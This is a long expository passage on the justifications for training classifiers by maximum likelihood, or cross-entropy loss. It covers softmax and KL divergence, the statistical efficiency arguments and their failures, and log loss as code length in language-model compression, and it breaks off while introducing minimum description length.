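# Why classifiers are trained by maximum likelihood: the arguments for cross-entropy loss and the assumptions they need

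## What a classifier is trained on and how the loss is computed

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email as spam or not spam, or a photograph by the kind of animal it shows. A language model is also a classifier, applied repeatedly, because at each step it chooses the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a fixed vocabulary. Developers build nearly all of these systems the same way. They start with a formula that has adjustable numbers, called parameters, and collect examples whose right answers they know. A computer then adjusts the parameters until the formula gives those answers as high a probability as it can. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood, while machine-learning engineers more often call it minimising the cross-entropy loss, or log loss.

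The case for training with log loss is less obvious than its popularity suggests, because most people who use a classifier want it to make few mistakes, and log loss does not count mistakes. Statistics, information theory, decision theory and learning theory each supply an argument for log loss. These arguments rest on different assumptions, and some researchers think that none of them singles it out. All sides use the same basic definitions.

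### Inputs, labels and probabilities

Let x be an input and y its label, which is one of K classes. The same input can come with different labels. A blurred photograph, for example, may show a cat, a dog or a rabbit. So in general, no rule that predicts a single label from x is always right. The vector η(x) lists the true conditional probabilities of the classes given x, and its entry ηₖ(x) is how often class k occurs with that input. If 60% of the photographs that look just like the blurred one show a cat, 30% a dog and 10% a rabbit, then η(x) = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

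Nobody observes η(x) directly. Each training example shows one label that occurred with x. For photographs or sentences, the same x rarely appears twice, so counting how often each label occurs with it does not give a useful estimate of η(x). A model has to generalize from one input to similar ones.

The usual model does this in two steps. It first computes K unrestricted numbers from the input, one per class, known as scores or logits: s₁, …, s_K. Then it turns the scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax:

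qₖ(x) = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

Suppose the scores for cat, dog and rabbit are 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, which sum to 10, so the model's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Lall and Boyd list several properties of the softmax in *ERM for Probabilistic Classification*, a set of Stanford lecture slides. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Equal scores give each of the K classes probability 1/K. A probability can get arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 but never reaches either, however far apart the scores are. With two classes, the softmax depends only on the difference s between the scores and reduces to the sigmoid function, q = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). Solving for s gives the logarithm of the odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), which statisticians call the logit.

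### Three ways to score one prediction

Now the label arrives, and it is "cat". The log loss of the prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label that occurred:

log loss = −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.357

The loss is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, as here. Base-2 logarithms would give it in bits, which connects the loss to the length of codes. The loss is zero if the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 1, and positive otherwise.

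Two other losses serve as points of comparison. The zero-one loss is 0 if the class with the highest predicted probability is the right one and 1 if it is not, and its average is the error rate. The squared error on probabilities, also called the Brier score, compares the whole list of predictions with a list that has a 1 for the label that occurred and 0 elsewhere, and adds up the squared differences. Here that is (0.7 − 1)² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. The same prediction would have scored as follows under each possible label:

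| Label that occurs | Probability the model gave it | Log loss | Zero-one loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.7 | 0.357 | 0 | 0.14 |
| dog | 0.2 | 1.609 | 1 | 1.14 |
| rabbit | 0.1 | 2.303 | 1 | 1.34 |

Zero-one loss depends only on which class has the highest probability, so a prediction of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 would also have scored zero on the cat. Log loss depends only on the probability of the label that occurred, so it isn't affected by how the model divided the remaining 0.3 between dog and rabbit. Squared error is affected, and an even split would have reduced it on the cat from 0.14 to 0.135. Squared error can never exceed 2, even on a confident mistake, while log loss can grow without limit. Log loss is 4.6 if the model gave the true label a probability of 0.01, 6.9 at 0.001, and infinite at zero.

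Log loss can also be written in terms of the scores, since the probabilities are computed from them. If class k occurs, the loss is −sₖ + ln(exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)). With two classes, it is ln(1 + exp(−s)) if the first class occurs and ln(1 + exp(s)) if the second does, so textbooks on two-class problems often call it the logistic loss.

### From one example to a data set

A classifier is trained on n labeled examples, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). The model assigns probability q(yᵢ | xᵢ) to the label of example i. If the examples are independent, the probability it assigns to all the labels together is the product of these n probabilities. This product, as a function of the model's parameters, is the likelihood, and the parameter values that maximize it are the maximum-likelihood estimate.

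Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With three examples whose labels received 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9, the likelihood is 0.315. The three log losses are 0.357, 0.693 and 0.105, and their sum, 1.155, is −ln 0.315. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, whatever maximizes the likelihood also minimizes the total log loss, and dividing by n does not move the minimum. Berzal (2025), in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, adds a practical reason to prefer the sum, which is that long products of small numbers underflow. Two thousand factors of one half multiply to about 10⁻⁶⁰², which rounds to zero in ordinary double precision.

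The quantity that training makes small is therefore the average

−(1/n) Σᵢ ln q(yᵢ | xᵢ)

over the examples at hand. What matters to a user is a different quantity, the expected log loss: the average over all the inputs and labels that the same source could produce, including those nobody has collected. The two can differ a great deal. The parameters owe their values to the training examples, so the training average tends to flatter the model, and a sufficiently flexible model can make it tiny by memorising. The remedy in Lall and Boyd is the standard one, which is to choose the parameters on one data set and judge the classifier by its average log loss on another. They also allow for a regulariser, an extra term added to the training average that keeps the parameters from growing too large.

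### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Which predictions make the expected log loss as low as possible? Fix one input x and drop it from the notation. Class k occurs with probability ηₖ, and the loss is then −ln qₖ, so the expected log loss is

H(η, q) = −Σₖ ηₖ ln qₖ

This is the cross-entropy of η and q. Two more definitions split it into a part the model can change and a part it cannot. The entropy of the labels is what one gets by putting the true probabilities in the place of the predictions:

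H(η) = −Σₖ ηₖ ln ηₖ

It is zero if one label is certain and largest, at ln K, if all K are equally likely. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the difference between the two:

KL(η‖q) = H(η, q) − H(η) = Σₖ ηₖ ln(ηₖ/qₖ)

So the expected log loss equals the entropy plus the KL divergence. The entropy depends only on the true probabilities η. The KL divergence is never negative, because ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive number t, with equality only at t = 1. Substituting t = qₖ/ηₖ for every class that can occur, multiplying by ηₖ and summing gives −KL(η‖q) ≤ Σₖ qₖ − Σₖ ηₖ ≤ 0, and equality throughout requires qₖ = ηₖ for every class. The true probabilities are therefore the unique minimiser of the expected log loss.

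For the blurred photograph, with η = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the model predicting (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the expected log loss is 0.6 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.927. This is the sum of the entropy, 0.898, and the KL divergence, 0.029. Even a model that predicted η exactly would have an expected loss of 0.898 on such photographs, so only 0.029 is avoidable. The same argument holds when we average over inputs, so the expected log loss over the whole source is lowest when q(x) = η(x) at every x that can occur.

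The true probabilities also minimise expected squared error. For the photograph, it is 0.54 at the true probabilities and 0.56 at the model's prediction. The expected zero-one loss is 0.4 for both predictions, and for any other that puts the cat first. Because log loss and squared error are both minimised in expectation by the true probabilities, an argument for log loss in particular needs a further reason.

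### One quantity, two names

The average log loss on a training set is called "negative log-likelihood" in statistics and "cross-entropy" in machine learning. Cross-entropy compares two distributions, so the label has to be written as a distribution too. One-hot encoding does this by putting all the weight on the labeled class, so "cat" becomes (1, 0, 0). If the model predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the cross-entropy is −(1 × ln 0.7 + 0 × ln 0.2 + 0 × ln 0.1) = −ln 0.7, which is the log loss. The entropy of a one-hot distribution is zero, so the KL divergence on a single example has the same value.

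It is easier to see how the average loss matches the formula for the expectation when inputs repeat. If ten copies of the blurred photograph are labelled "cat" six times, "dog" three times and "rabbit" once, and each gets the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), their average log loss is 0.927. This equals the cross-entropy of the label frequencies with the prediction.

Cross-entropy and KL divergence differ when the targets are themselves probabilities, as when three of four doctors agree on a diagnosis and the target is 0.75. The cross-entropy is then larger by the entropy of the targets, which does not depend on the parameters, so both have the same minimiser. Several older papers use "cross entropy" for what is now called the KL divergence, a confusion that the term "log loss" avoids.

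### How log loss reached neural networks

The two-class model is older than machine learning. Cramer (2003), in *The origins and development of the logit model*, traces it to the medical statistician Joseph Berkson. In 1944 Berkson proposed the logistic curve for experiments that relate the dose of a substance to the chance that an organism survives, and he coined the word "logit". He spent decades attacking maximum likelihood and promoting a different fitting method, minimum chi-squared.

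Cox (1958) extended the model beyond laboratory work to the general problem of a sequence of zeros and ones in which the chance of a one depends on other variables. This is logistic regression, and a neural network with a softmax output is in effect the same model, applied to features computed by the network's earlier layers. Cox did not fit the model by maximum likelihood either, so the history of log loss does not begin here. Battey (2022), in *D. R. Cox*, considers the omission deliberate, since the technique had been in print since 1925 and Cox certainly knew of it. Cox worked instead with exact conditional distributions, which were laborious to compute. Battey also shows how the logistic form follows from the likelihood of yes-or-no outcomes. The logistic function is the only function of a weighted sum of the inputs that lets a few simple totals hold all the information in the data about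 the weights. Each total is one input variable summed over the cases where the outcome was a one.

Versions of logistic regression for more than two classes appeared independently in 1960, 1966 and 1969. Convenience was a big reason maximum likelihood became the normal way to fit these models. According to Cramer, this happened only when commercial statistics packages included routines for it, probably from 1977 on.

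Neural network training went through a similar change about ten years later. Backpropagation, the method for computing how each parameter affects the loss, had become popular in the mid-1980s together with squared error. Baum and Wilczek (1988), in *Supervised Learning of Probability Distributions by Neural Networks*, proposed treating the outputs as probabilities and maximising the log-likelihood instead. In their example of medical diagnosis, each input represented a symptom and each output was the probability that the patient had a particular illness. They objected to squared error partly because practitioners customarily replaced the targets 0 and 1 with arbitrary values such as 0.2 and 0.8, since training could not make the outputs reach 0 or 1. They also expected log-likelihood to give more accurate predictions, but ran no experiment.

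Solla, Levin and Fleisher (1988), in *Accelerated Learning in Layered Neural Networks*, compared squared error with the KL divergence experimentally. They trained small networks to tell strings of ten binary digits with two blocks of ones from strings with three, using 100 of the 792 such strings. They used the same random starting parameters for both losses and varied how many neighbouring digits each hidden unit received. With three digits per unit, successful runs took an average of 1,995 passes through the training set under squared error and 593 under the KL divergence. With six digits, they took 2,147 and 189. The KL divergence did not improve accuracy on strings outside the training set in either case. With three digits per unit, accuracy was 95% under squared error and 91% under the KL divergence, and with six it was 68% under both. With only two digits per unit, many runs got stuck,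 and the two losses took almost exactly the same time over all runs, including failures, though the KL divergence did better on unseen strings (91% against 83%). The experiment covered one toy problem with ten starting points per setting. It supports a claim about the speed of training, and Solla and colleagues left open whether the KL divergence is preferable in general.

Both proposals treated every output as a separate yes-or-no question. When the classes are mutually exclusive, their probabilities must add up to 1, but the outputs of separate sigmoids need not. Bridle, in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, a paper on speech recognition, solved this with the normalised exponential, which he named softmax because it is a smooth version of picking the largest score. Bridle knew that squared error already has the true probabilities as its target, but still replaced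 it with the logarithm of the output for the correct class. The paper derives this logarithm in two ways. The first derivation starts from the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the outputs. In the second, the classifier picks its answer at random according to its own output probabilities, and the best parameters are those that maximise the likelihood, which is the probability that it gets every training label right.

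### Six assumptions

Bridle, writing about fitting a separate distribution to the inputs of each class, says maximum likelihood is appropriate if the family of distributions includes the correct one, which is unknown in most practical problems. Berzal states the same condition and adds that the examples must be independent and come from the same distribution. The arguments for log loss rely on different combinations of these two assumptions and four others.

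1. The training examples are independent draws from a single distribution, and the inputs that the classifier will meet in use come from that distribution too.
2. The labels are draws from the probabilities the user wants to know. If the user wants the frequency of an illness, the labels record who had the illness, and not who received the diagnosis.
3. The model family is well specified: some setting of the parameters makes q(x) equal to η(x) for every input. A family without such a setting is misspecified.
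4. A parameter setting that minimises the training loss exists, and the training procedure finds it.
5. The data are ample for the flexibility of the model, so that the average log loss on the sample is close to the expected log loss.
6. The user wants the probabilities themselves, or else the single most probable class.

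## The statistical case: maximum likelihood as the most efficient estimator

The true probabilities minimize both expected log loss and expected squared error, so training on either would recover them with unlimited data and a well-specified model. The statistical case for log loss is that, with finite data, no other method can be expected to get closer to the true parameters from the same examples, at least when there are many of them. Ronald Fisher, the British statistician who named maximum likelihood, called this property efficiency.

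### Deriving the loss from the labels

If the labels are independent given their inputs, minus the logarithm of their likelihood is the total log loss. For labels that are 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, this is

−Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

*Maximum likelihood and losses for classification* (Chizat, 2020) also applies maximum likelihood to predicting numbers. This gives squared error if the noise around the prediction is normally distributed, and absolute error if it follows a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. The choice of loss for numbers therefore depends on an assumption about the noise. Labels need no such assumption, because the probability p of a yes-or-no label fully determines its distribution, and the same holds for K classes given the probability of each. The formula for p can still be wrong, as can the assumption that the examples are independent.

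Why anyone should maximise the likelihood in the first place is a separate matter.

### Why the estimate approaches the truth

Let θ₀ be the true parameter and θ̂ the maximum-likelihood estimate from n examples. An estimator is consistent if the probability that it misses θ₀ by more than any given margin goes to zero as n grows.

By the law of large numbers, the average log loss over the examples converges to the expected log loss for any fixed θ. The expected log loss at θ exceeds that at θ₀ by the average KL divergence between their predictions, which is zero only if θ and θ₀ give the same probabilities. So θ₀ is the only minimiser of the expected loss if the parameter is identifiable, meaning that no two values of it give the same probabilities. Softmax scores are not identifiable, because adding the same constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. The usual fix is to set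 one score to zero. Neural network parameters are not identifiable either, because swapping two hidden units leaves every output unchanged. For neural networks, the argument can show at best that maximum likelihood recovers the right probabilities, not a particular set of parameters.

This argument has a gap. The average loss converges at each θ separately, but at every sample size some bad θ might still have a low average loss by chance. With finitely many candidates, this eventually stops happening. For infinitely many, Abraham Wald closed the gap in 1949 by assuming that the set of parameters is closed and bounded and that the log-likelihood doesn't vary too wildly. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2006), in the Encyclopedia of Statistical Sciences, notes that typical examples often violate Wald's conditions. Harald Cramér's 1946 proof instead assumes smoothness and shows that the equation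 "slope of the log-likelihood = 0" has some solution close to the truth. That is enough for logistic regression, because its log loss is convex in the weights and the equation therefore normally has only one solution.

### How large the remaining error is

Take a model with one parameter. The score of an example is the derivative of ln q(y | x) with respect to θ. At the true parameter its mean is zero, and its variance is the Fisher information:

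I(θ) = E[(∂ ln q(y | x)/∂θ)²] = −E[∂² ln q(y | x)/∂θ²]

By the second expression, the information is also the curvature of the expected log loss at its minimum. If the curvature is high, random error in the average training loss moves the minimum only a little.

The two expressions together give the size of the error. The average score is zero at θ̂, so approximating it by a straight line near θ₀ gives θ̂ − θ₀ ≈ (average score at θ₀)/I. The average score at θ₀ has variance I/n, so the estimate has variance (I/n)/I² = 1/(nI). Cramér's theorem makes this precise. The distribution of √n(θ̂ − θ₀) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/I(θ₀) as n grows. With several parameters, I is a matrix and its inverse replaces 1/I.

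No unbiased estimator T, meaning one whose average is θ whatever θ is, can have a variance below 1/(nI), which is called the Cramér–Rao bound. This follows from differentiating E[T] = θ, which shows that the covariance of T with the total score is 1. A squared covariance can't exceed the product of the two variances, so 1 ≤ Var(T) × nI. In large samples, the variance of the maximum likelihood estimator equals this bound.

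### A worked comparison with squared error

Suppose a binary label y is 1 with probability p = σ(θx), where σ is the sigmoid function. The true θ is 1, and x is 1 or 4 with equal chance. Given x, the label has variance v = p(1 − p). For one example, the derivative with respect to θ is −(y − p)x for the log loss and, up to a constant factor, −(y − p)xv for the squared error. The two losses therefore weight the residual y − p differently.

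| | x = 1 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.731 | 0.982 |
| v | 0.1966 | 0.0177 |
| Weight of the residual under log loss, x | 1 | 4 |
| Weight of the residual under squared error, xv | 0.197 | 0.071 |
| Share of the Fisher information | 41% | 59% |

For maximum likelihood, I = E[x²v] = ½(0.1966 + 16 × 0.01766) = 0.2396, and the variance of the estimate is

1/(nI) ≈ 4.17/n

For squared error, the variance of the slope and the curvature are no longer equal, so they don't cancel. The variance of the estimate is

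E[x²v³] / (n (E[x²v²])²) = 0.003844/(n × 0.02182²) ≈ 8.07/n

Squared error needs about 1.9 times as many examples as log loss for the same accuracy. The examples at x = 4 hold more than half of the information about θ, but squared error puts little weight on them because their probabilities are close to 1. If we threw those examples away and used log loss on the rest, the variance would be 10.2/n, which is not much worse than the variance of squared error on all the examples.

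Squared error can't be more efficient than log loss in any model of this form. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives (E[x²v²])² ≤ E[x²v] × E[x²v³], with equality only if v is the same at every nonzero input. If all the probabilities are near one half, v is nearly constant and the advantage of log loss almost disappears. Dividing each squared error by an estimate of v, as in weighted least squares, would also remove the advantage.

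In this example, the choice of loss matters if the user needs accurate probabilities, but not if they need only the predicted class. In the large-sample approximation, the average excess log loss is 0.50/n after training on log loss and 0.97/n after training on squared error. The model trained on log loss also has about half the excess squared error, because both kinds of excess are proportional to (θ̂ − 1)² near the true value θ = 1. But any positive θ makes class 1 more probable at both inputs, so both models make the same predictions and are wrong 14% of the time.

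### What "efficient" promises

The Cramér–Rao bound covers unbiased estimators, but maximum-likelihood estimates generally have some bias in finite samples. Statisticians long thought that 1/I was nevertheless a lower bound on the large-sample variance of any reasonable estimator. In 1951 Joseph Hodges found an exception. His estimator for the mean of a normal distribution is the sample mean, multiplied by a fixed fraction whenever it lies within n^(−1/4) of zero. In large samples it does as well as maximum likelihood when the true mean is not zero, and better when it is. Lucien Le Cam then proved that the parameter values where an estimator can beat 1/I have a total length of zero, and that such an estimator has larger errors at nearby values.

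Jaroslav Hájek later proved a version of the efficiency result for regular estimators, those whose error has the same large-sample distribution when the true parameter shifts by an amount of order 1/√n. For every regular estimator, √n times the error converges in distribution to a normal variable with variance 1/I plus independent noise. For maximum likelihood, that noise is zero. So in a smooth, well-specified model with a fixed number of parameters, no regular estimator has a more concentrated error than maximum likelihood as n goes to infinity. If the model is misspecified, the estimate converges to the parameters with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, and the efficiency result no longer applies.

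Other methods can be equally efficient. The Encyclopedia of Statistical Sciences lists Bayes estimators among the efficient ones, along with estimators that correct a rougher estimate in a single step. Minimum chi-squared, Berkson's preferred method, is also efficient when there are many observations at each input. The theorem gives a reason to prefer log loss to plain squared error, but it doesn't make log loss the only good choice.

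### What classifiers give up by not modelling their inputs

The log-probability of a whole example, input included, is ln p(x, y) = ln p(y | x) + ln p(x). Log loss uses only the first term, the conditional log-likelihood. Omitting the second term loses no information about the conditional probabilities if the distribution of the inputs shares no parameters with them. In the worked comparison, for instance, x is 1 or 4 with equal probability whatever θ is. If there are shared parameters, the inputs carry information about them that log loss does not use.

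Efron (1975) measured how much efficiency logistic regression loses by not modeling the inputs in a standard case, where the inputs of each of two classes follow a normal distribution, with different means and the same covariance. The log-odds are then linear in x, so logistic regression is well specified. Normal discrimination instead estimates the means and the covariance and computes the class probabilities from them by Bayes' rule. Efron found logistic regression to be typically between one half and two thirds as efficient, so it needs 1.5 to 2 times as many examples. This doesn't contradict the Cramér–Rao bound, which is lower for normal discrimination because that model makes an extra assumption about the inputs. If that assumption is false, normal discrimination can converge to the wrong probabilities, while logistic regression stays consistent as long as the log-odds are linear.

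Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, found the same trade-off between logistic regression and naive Bayes, a method that treats the input variables as independent within each class. Logistic regression has the lower error when data are plentiful. Naive Bayes levels off at a higher error but may approach that level with far fewer examples, so it can be the better choice when the training set is small.

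The factor of 1.5 to 2 in Efron's case is about as large as the factor of 1.9 by which log loss beat squared error above. Someone who cared only about efficiency would therefore have to model the inputs too. Most people who build classifiers don't, because an accurate model of photographs is much harder to write down than a model of their labels. They accept lower efficiency in return for weaker assumptions, so efficiency alone can't be their reason for using log loss.

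### Fisher's changing reasons and the long search for a proof

*R. A. Fisher and the Making of Maximum Likelihood 1912–1922* (Aldrich, 1997) describes how Fisher gave the method three justifications and three names over that decade, and efficiency was not the first justification. In 1912 he called the method the "absolute criterion". He complained that fitting a curve by least squares gives a different answer if one rescales the horizontal axis, and that the method of moments, which matches averages of powers, involves an arbitrary choice of equations. He justified his own method by a "principle of inverse probability", which went directly from the probability of the data given the parameters to the relative probability of the parameters given the data.

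Kirstine Smith objected in 1916 that for continuous measurements the probability being maximised is infinitely small. Her objection doesn't affect classifiers, because each label has an ordinary probability. Karl Pearson agreed with Smith, turned down Fisher's reply for his journal and asked for a better rationale. By 1921 Fisher had separated likelihood from probability and called the estimate the "optimum". In 1922 he introduced the name "maximum likelihood" and argued for the method from how estimates vary between samples.

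The proof took much longer. *The Epic Story of Maximum Likelihood* (Stigler, 2007) traces three attempts by Fisher. In November 1921 he announced that maximum-likelihood estimates are always sufficient, meaning they hold all the information in the sample about the parameter. This is false, and in the version printed in 1922 he said only that he believed it but could not prove it rigorously. His second proof, in 1925, did not rely on sufficiency but treated approximately normal distributions as exactly normal. In 1930 the American statistician Harold Hotelling published his own proof, which does not hold as generally as he claimed. The same year he wrote to Fisher asking whether another estimator might beat maximum likelihood at particular parameter values, which is roughly what Hodges showed two decades later.

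Fisher answered with a third proof, limited to data that fall into a finite number of categories and to estimates that are smooth functions of the observed proportions. Stigler considers it correct, or at least possible to complete. It covers the worked comparison, where two inputs and two labels make four categories. Joseph Doob and Daniel Dugué made new mistakes in the 1930s, and Wald and Cramér gave the first satisfactory general treatments in the 1940s, under long and restrictive conditions. Stigler concludes that maximum likelihood is often useful where no theorem covers it, but that users risk applying it to a case where it fails without realizing it.

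### Small samples

Le Cam, who contributed much of the modern theory, was irritated when people cited it as proof that maximum likelihood is always best. His *Maximum Likelihood* (1990) offers the basic rule "Do not trust any principle" and collects counterexamples.

One counterexample is a logistic model of an experiment in which rats receive one of three doses of a chemical, ten rats to a dose, and each rat either responds or doesn't. The only unknown is the constant term in the log-odds. Berkson's version of minimum chi-squared fits the model to the observed log-odds at each dose by weighted least squares. Le Cam reports each method's mean squared error multiplied by the Fisher information, so that 1 corresponds to the Cramér–Rao bound. Over three settings of the true constant, the result is between 1.06 and 1.27 for maximum likelihood and between 0.91 and 0.96 for Berkson's method, which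 can fall below 1 because it is biased. In samples this small the maximum-likelihood estimate is sometimes infinite, and the calculation then uses a finite value instead.

This shows that maximum likelihood is not best at every sample size. But Berkson's method is not a better way to train classifiers, because it needs many rats at each dose. If the experimenters spread the rats over ever more doses, with only a few at each, maximum likelihood remains consistent and Berkson's method does not. Training sets of photographs or sentences are similarly spread out, since the same input rarely occurs twice.

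Another of Le Cam's examples, adapted from Raghu Raj Bahadur, is a smooth one-parameter model that meets all of Cramér's conditions, yet its maximum-likelihood estimate goes to infinity whatever the true value. Cramér's theorem guarantees that the likelihood equation has a solution near the true value, but in this model the likelihood is highest elsewhere. In a simpler version of the model, adding random noise to the data makes the estimate consistent. This kind of failure can't happen in ordinary logistic regression, where the loss is convex.

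### When the number of parameters grows

*Consistent Estimates Based on Partially Consistent Observations* (Neyman and Scott, 1948) describes a more practical failure. Suppose a laboratory measures many different quantities twice each with one instrument and wants to estimate σ², the variance of the instrument's error. Each quantity has its own unknown true value, so every new pair of readings a and b adds a parameter. Maximum likelihood estimates the true value by the average of the two readings. Each reading differs from that average by half of a − b, so the estimated variance is the average of (a − b)²/4 over all pairs. The expected value of (a − b)² is 2σ², so the estimate converges to σ²/2, half the true variance, as the number of pairs grows. With m readings of each quantity, it converges to (m − 1)/m times the true variance. This error is easy to correct once known, but maximum likelihood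 does not supply the correction. The paper also gives a case where the maximum likelihood estimate is consistent but not efficient.

The same thing happens with labels and log loss. Suppose doctors observe each patient once without a drug and once with it, and record whether a symptom appears. Patient i has log-odds αᵢ without the drug and αᵢ + β with it. Patients with the same outcome both times don't affect the estimate of β, because an infinite αᵢ fits them perfectly. Among the others, a proportion σ(β) have the symptom only with the drug. The best-fitting αᵢ for these patients is −β̂/2, so their fitted probability of the symptom with the drug is σ(β̂/2). Maximum likelihood matches σ(β̂/2) to σ(β), so β̂ converges to 2β. If β = 1, for example, the drug multiplies the odds of the symptom by about 2.7, but the estimated factor converges to about 7.4.

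*Revisiting the Neyman-Scott model* (2013) attributes the failure to an ill-defined model and argues that maximum likelihood works well after a simple recasting. Recasting does help, because the differences a − b don't involve the unknown true values, and maximum likelihood applied to them alone gives the right variance. But a user has to know that the model needs recasting, and counting parameters is not a reliable test. Le Cam points out that when a distribution is completely unknown, the observed proportions are its maximum-likelihood estimate, and they behave well even though the distribution has infinitely many unknowns. The pairs cause trouble because the data on each αᵢ, or on each true value, never accumulate. The theorem also doesn't cover large neural networks, which can have more parameters than training examples, so their success with log loss needs an explanation other than efficiency.

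## The information-theoretic case: log loss as code length

Efficiency measures how close an estimate comes to the true parameters, so it assumes that true parameters exist. Information theory gives log loss a meaning that doesn't need this assumption. Suppose Alice wants to send a list of labels to Bob, who has the inputs and a copy of the model. If she uses the model's predictions to compress the list, the length of her message is the total log loss in bits, plus at most two bits. A model with low log loss therefore compresses the labels well.

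### Why a probability is a code length

A code gives each label a string of binary digits, its code word. Alice sends many labels in a row without separators, so Bob must be able to tell where each code word ends. He can if the code is a prefix code, meaning that no code word is the beginning of another, as with 0, 10 and 11. With 0, 10 and 01, the string 010 could mean the first label then the second, or the third then the first.

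Short code words are scarce. If a prefix code has words of lengths L₁, …, L_K, then

2^(−L₁) + … + 2^(−L_K) ≤ 1

In a binary prefix code, no word is the beginning of another. The Kraft inequality is the fact that the values of 2^(−L), where L is the length of a word, add up to at most 1 over all the words in such a code. A long enough sequence of fair coin tosses, written as binary digits, begins with a particular word of length L with probability 2^(−L). The sequence can begin with at most one word of the code, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. Conversely, any whole-number lengths that satisfy the inequality are the word lengths of some prefix code. A word of length L therefore corresponds to a probability of 2^(−L), and a label with predicted probability q can have a word of −log₂ q bits, rounded up.

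In the following example, the model overrates rabbits and underrates cats:

| Label | True probability | Code word based on it | Predicted probability | Code word based on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 10 |
| dog | 1/4 | 10 | 1/4 | 11 |
| rabbit | 1/4 | 11 | 1/2 | 0 |

The code based on the true probabilities uses ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits per label on average, which is the entropy. The code based on the predictions uses ½ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 1 = 1.75 bits, which is the cross-entropy. The wrong predictions add 0.25 bits per label, which is the KL divergence. No code can average fewer than 1.5 bits per label, a theorem that goes back to Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948).

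Alice can use the predictions without believing them. As Grünwald stresses in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, a code based on some distribution still works, and the message still has a definite length, if the data come from a different distribution or from no distribution at all.

### Coding a whole sequence

Rounding code lengths up to whole bits matters when predictions are confident. A label with probability 0.99 should take 0.014 bits, but a code word has at least one bit. Arithmetic coding, which dates from the 1970s, avoids this problem by rounding only once, for the whole message.

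Suppose the model gives cat, dog and rabbit probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for each of three photographs, and the labels are cat, dog, cat. Alice starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the probabilities. The first label is cat, so she keeps the part from 0 to 0.7. She divides this part in the same proportions and keeps the share for dog, from 0.49 to 0.63. The third label is cat, which narrows the interval to 0.49 to 0.588. The width of the final interval, 0.098, is the product 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7, which is the likelihood of the three labels.

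Alice needs enough binary digits to pick out a point in this interval. The digits 1000, read as the start of a binary fraction, stand for the numbers from 0.5 to 0.5625, which all lie inside it. Four digits are therefore enough, compared with a total log loss of −log₂ 0.098 ≈ 3.35 bits. Bob decodes the message by making the same divisions and seeing that 0.5 lies in the share for cat, then dog, then cat. For a sequence of any length, the message exceeds the total log loss by less than two bits, ignoring tiny errors in computer arithmetic.

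Bob's predictions must match Alice's exactly, because even a difference in the last digit of a probability can garble everything after it. *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (Adams, Neubauer and colleagues, 2026) lists what they need to share when the model is a language model, including the tokenizer and the rule for how much earlier text the model receives.

### Language models as compressors

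Arithmetic coding turns a language model into a program for compressing text. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tried this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It reduced the first billion bytes of the English Wikipedia to 8.3% of their size, while the common compression program gzip reduced them to 32.3%. Chinchilla's training data were mostly text, but it also reduced patches of photographs to 48.0% and recorded speech to 21.0%. PNG and FLAC, which are designed for images and sound, reached 58.5% and 30.3%. (These figures come from the paper's main table. Its abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4% for Chinchilla.)

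More recent results are similar. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Invocation Bottleneck in LLM-Based Lossless Compression*, used a model with only half a billion parameters. It compressed Simple English Wikipedia articles to 0.88 bits per byte and source code to 0.58, compared with 2.41 and 1.38 for xz, the best conventional program they tested, but decompression was more than a thousand times slower. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, compressed text written by language models, and halved its compressed size by fine-tuning the compressing model on the same kind of text.

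Yan and colleagues also tried a simpler code that uses only the order in which the model ranks the next tokens. With the same model and Wikipedia articles, it needed 1.31 bits per byte, compared with 0.88 for arithmetic coding. The simpler code uses two bits for every token that the model ranked first, however confident the prediction, while arithmetic coding can use a small fraction of a bit. A more refined code for the ranks would narrow the gap, but part of arithmetic coding's advantage comes from using the probabilities themselves.

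These figures leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If Alice had to send it with the gigabyte of Wikipedia, her message would be 140 times as long as the original text. Delétang and colleagues also trained a network of 3.2 million parameters on the first tenth of the same text. It compressed the full gigabyte to 17.0% of its original size, or 17.7% with its parameters included.

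### Charging for the model

Leaving out the model is reasonable if Bob already has it. But if Alice trained the model on the labels she wants to send, Bob can't have it yet. If the model has memorised those labels, the message is almost empty, but Bob can't decode it without the parameters, which now contain the labels.

In 1978, Jorma Rissanen, one of the inventors of arithmetic coding, used this point as the basis for a theory of learning called minimum description length. In its simplest form, Alice describes a model, then sends the labels coded with it, and she picks the model that minimizes the total length. The log loss on the training data is the length of the second part only. A short total length is good evidence of a real pattern, because hardly any random data can be compressed. Grünwald shows that if the labels are fair coin tosses, a code fixed in advance has less than one chance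 in a million of saving more than 20 bits.

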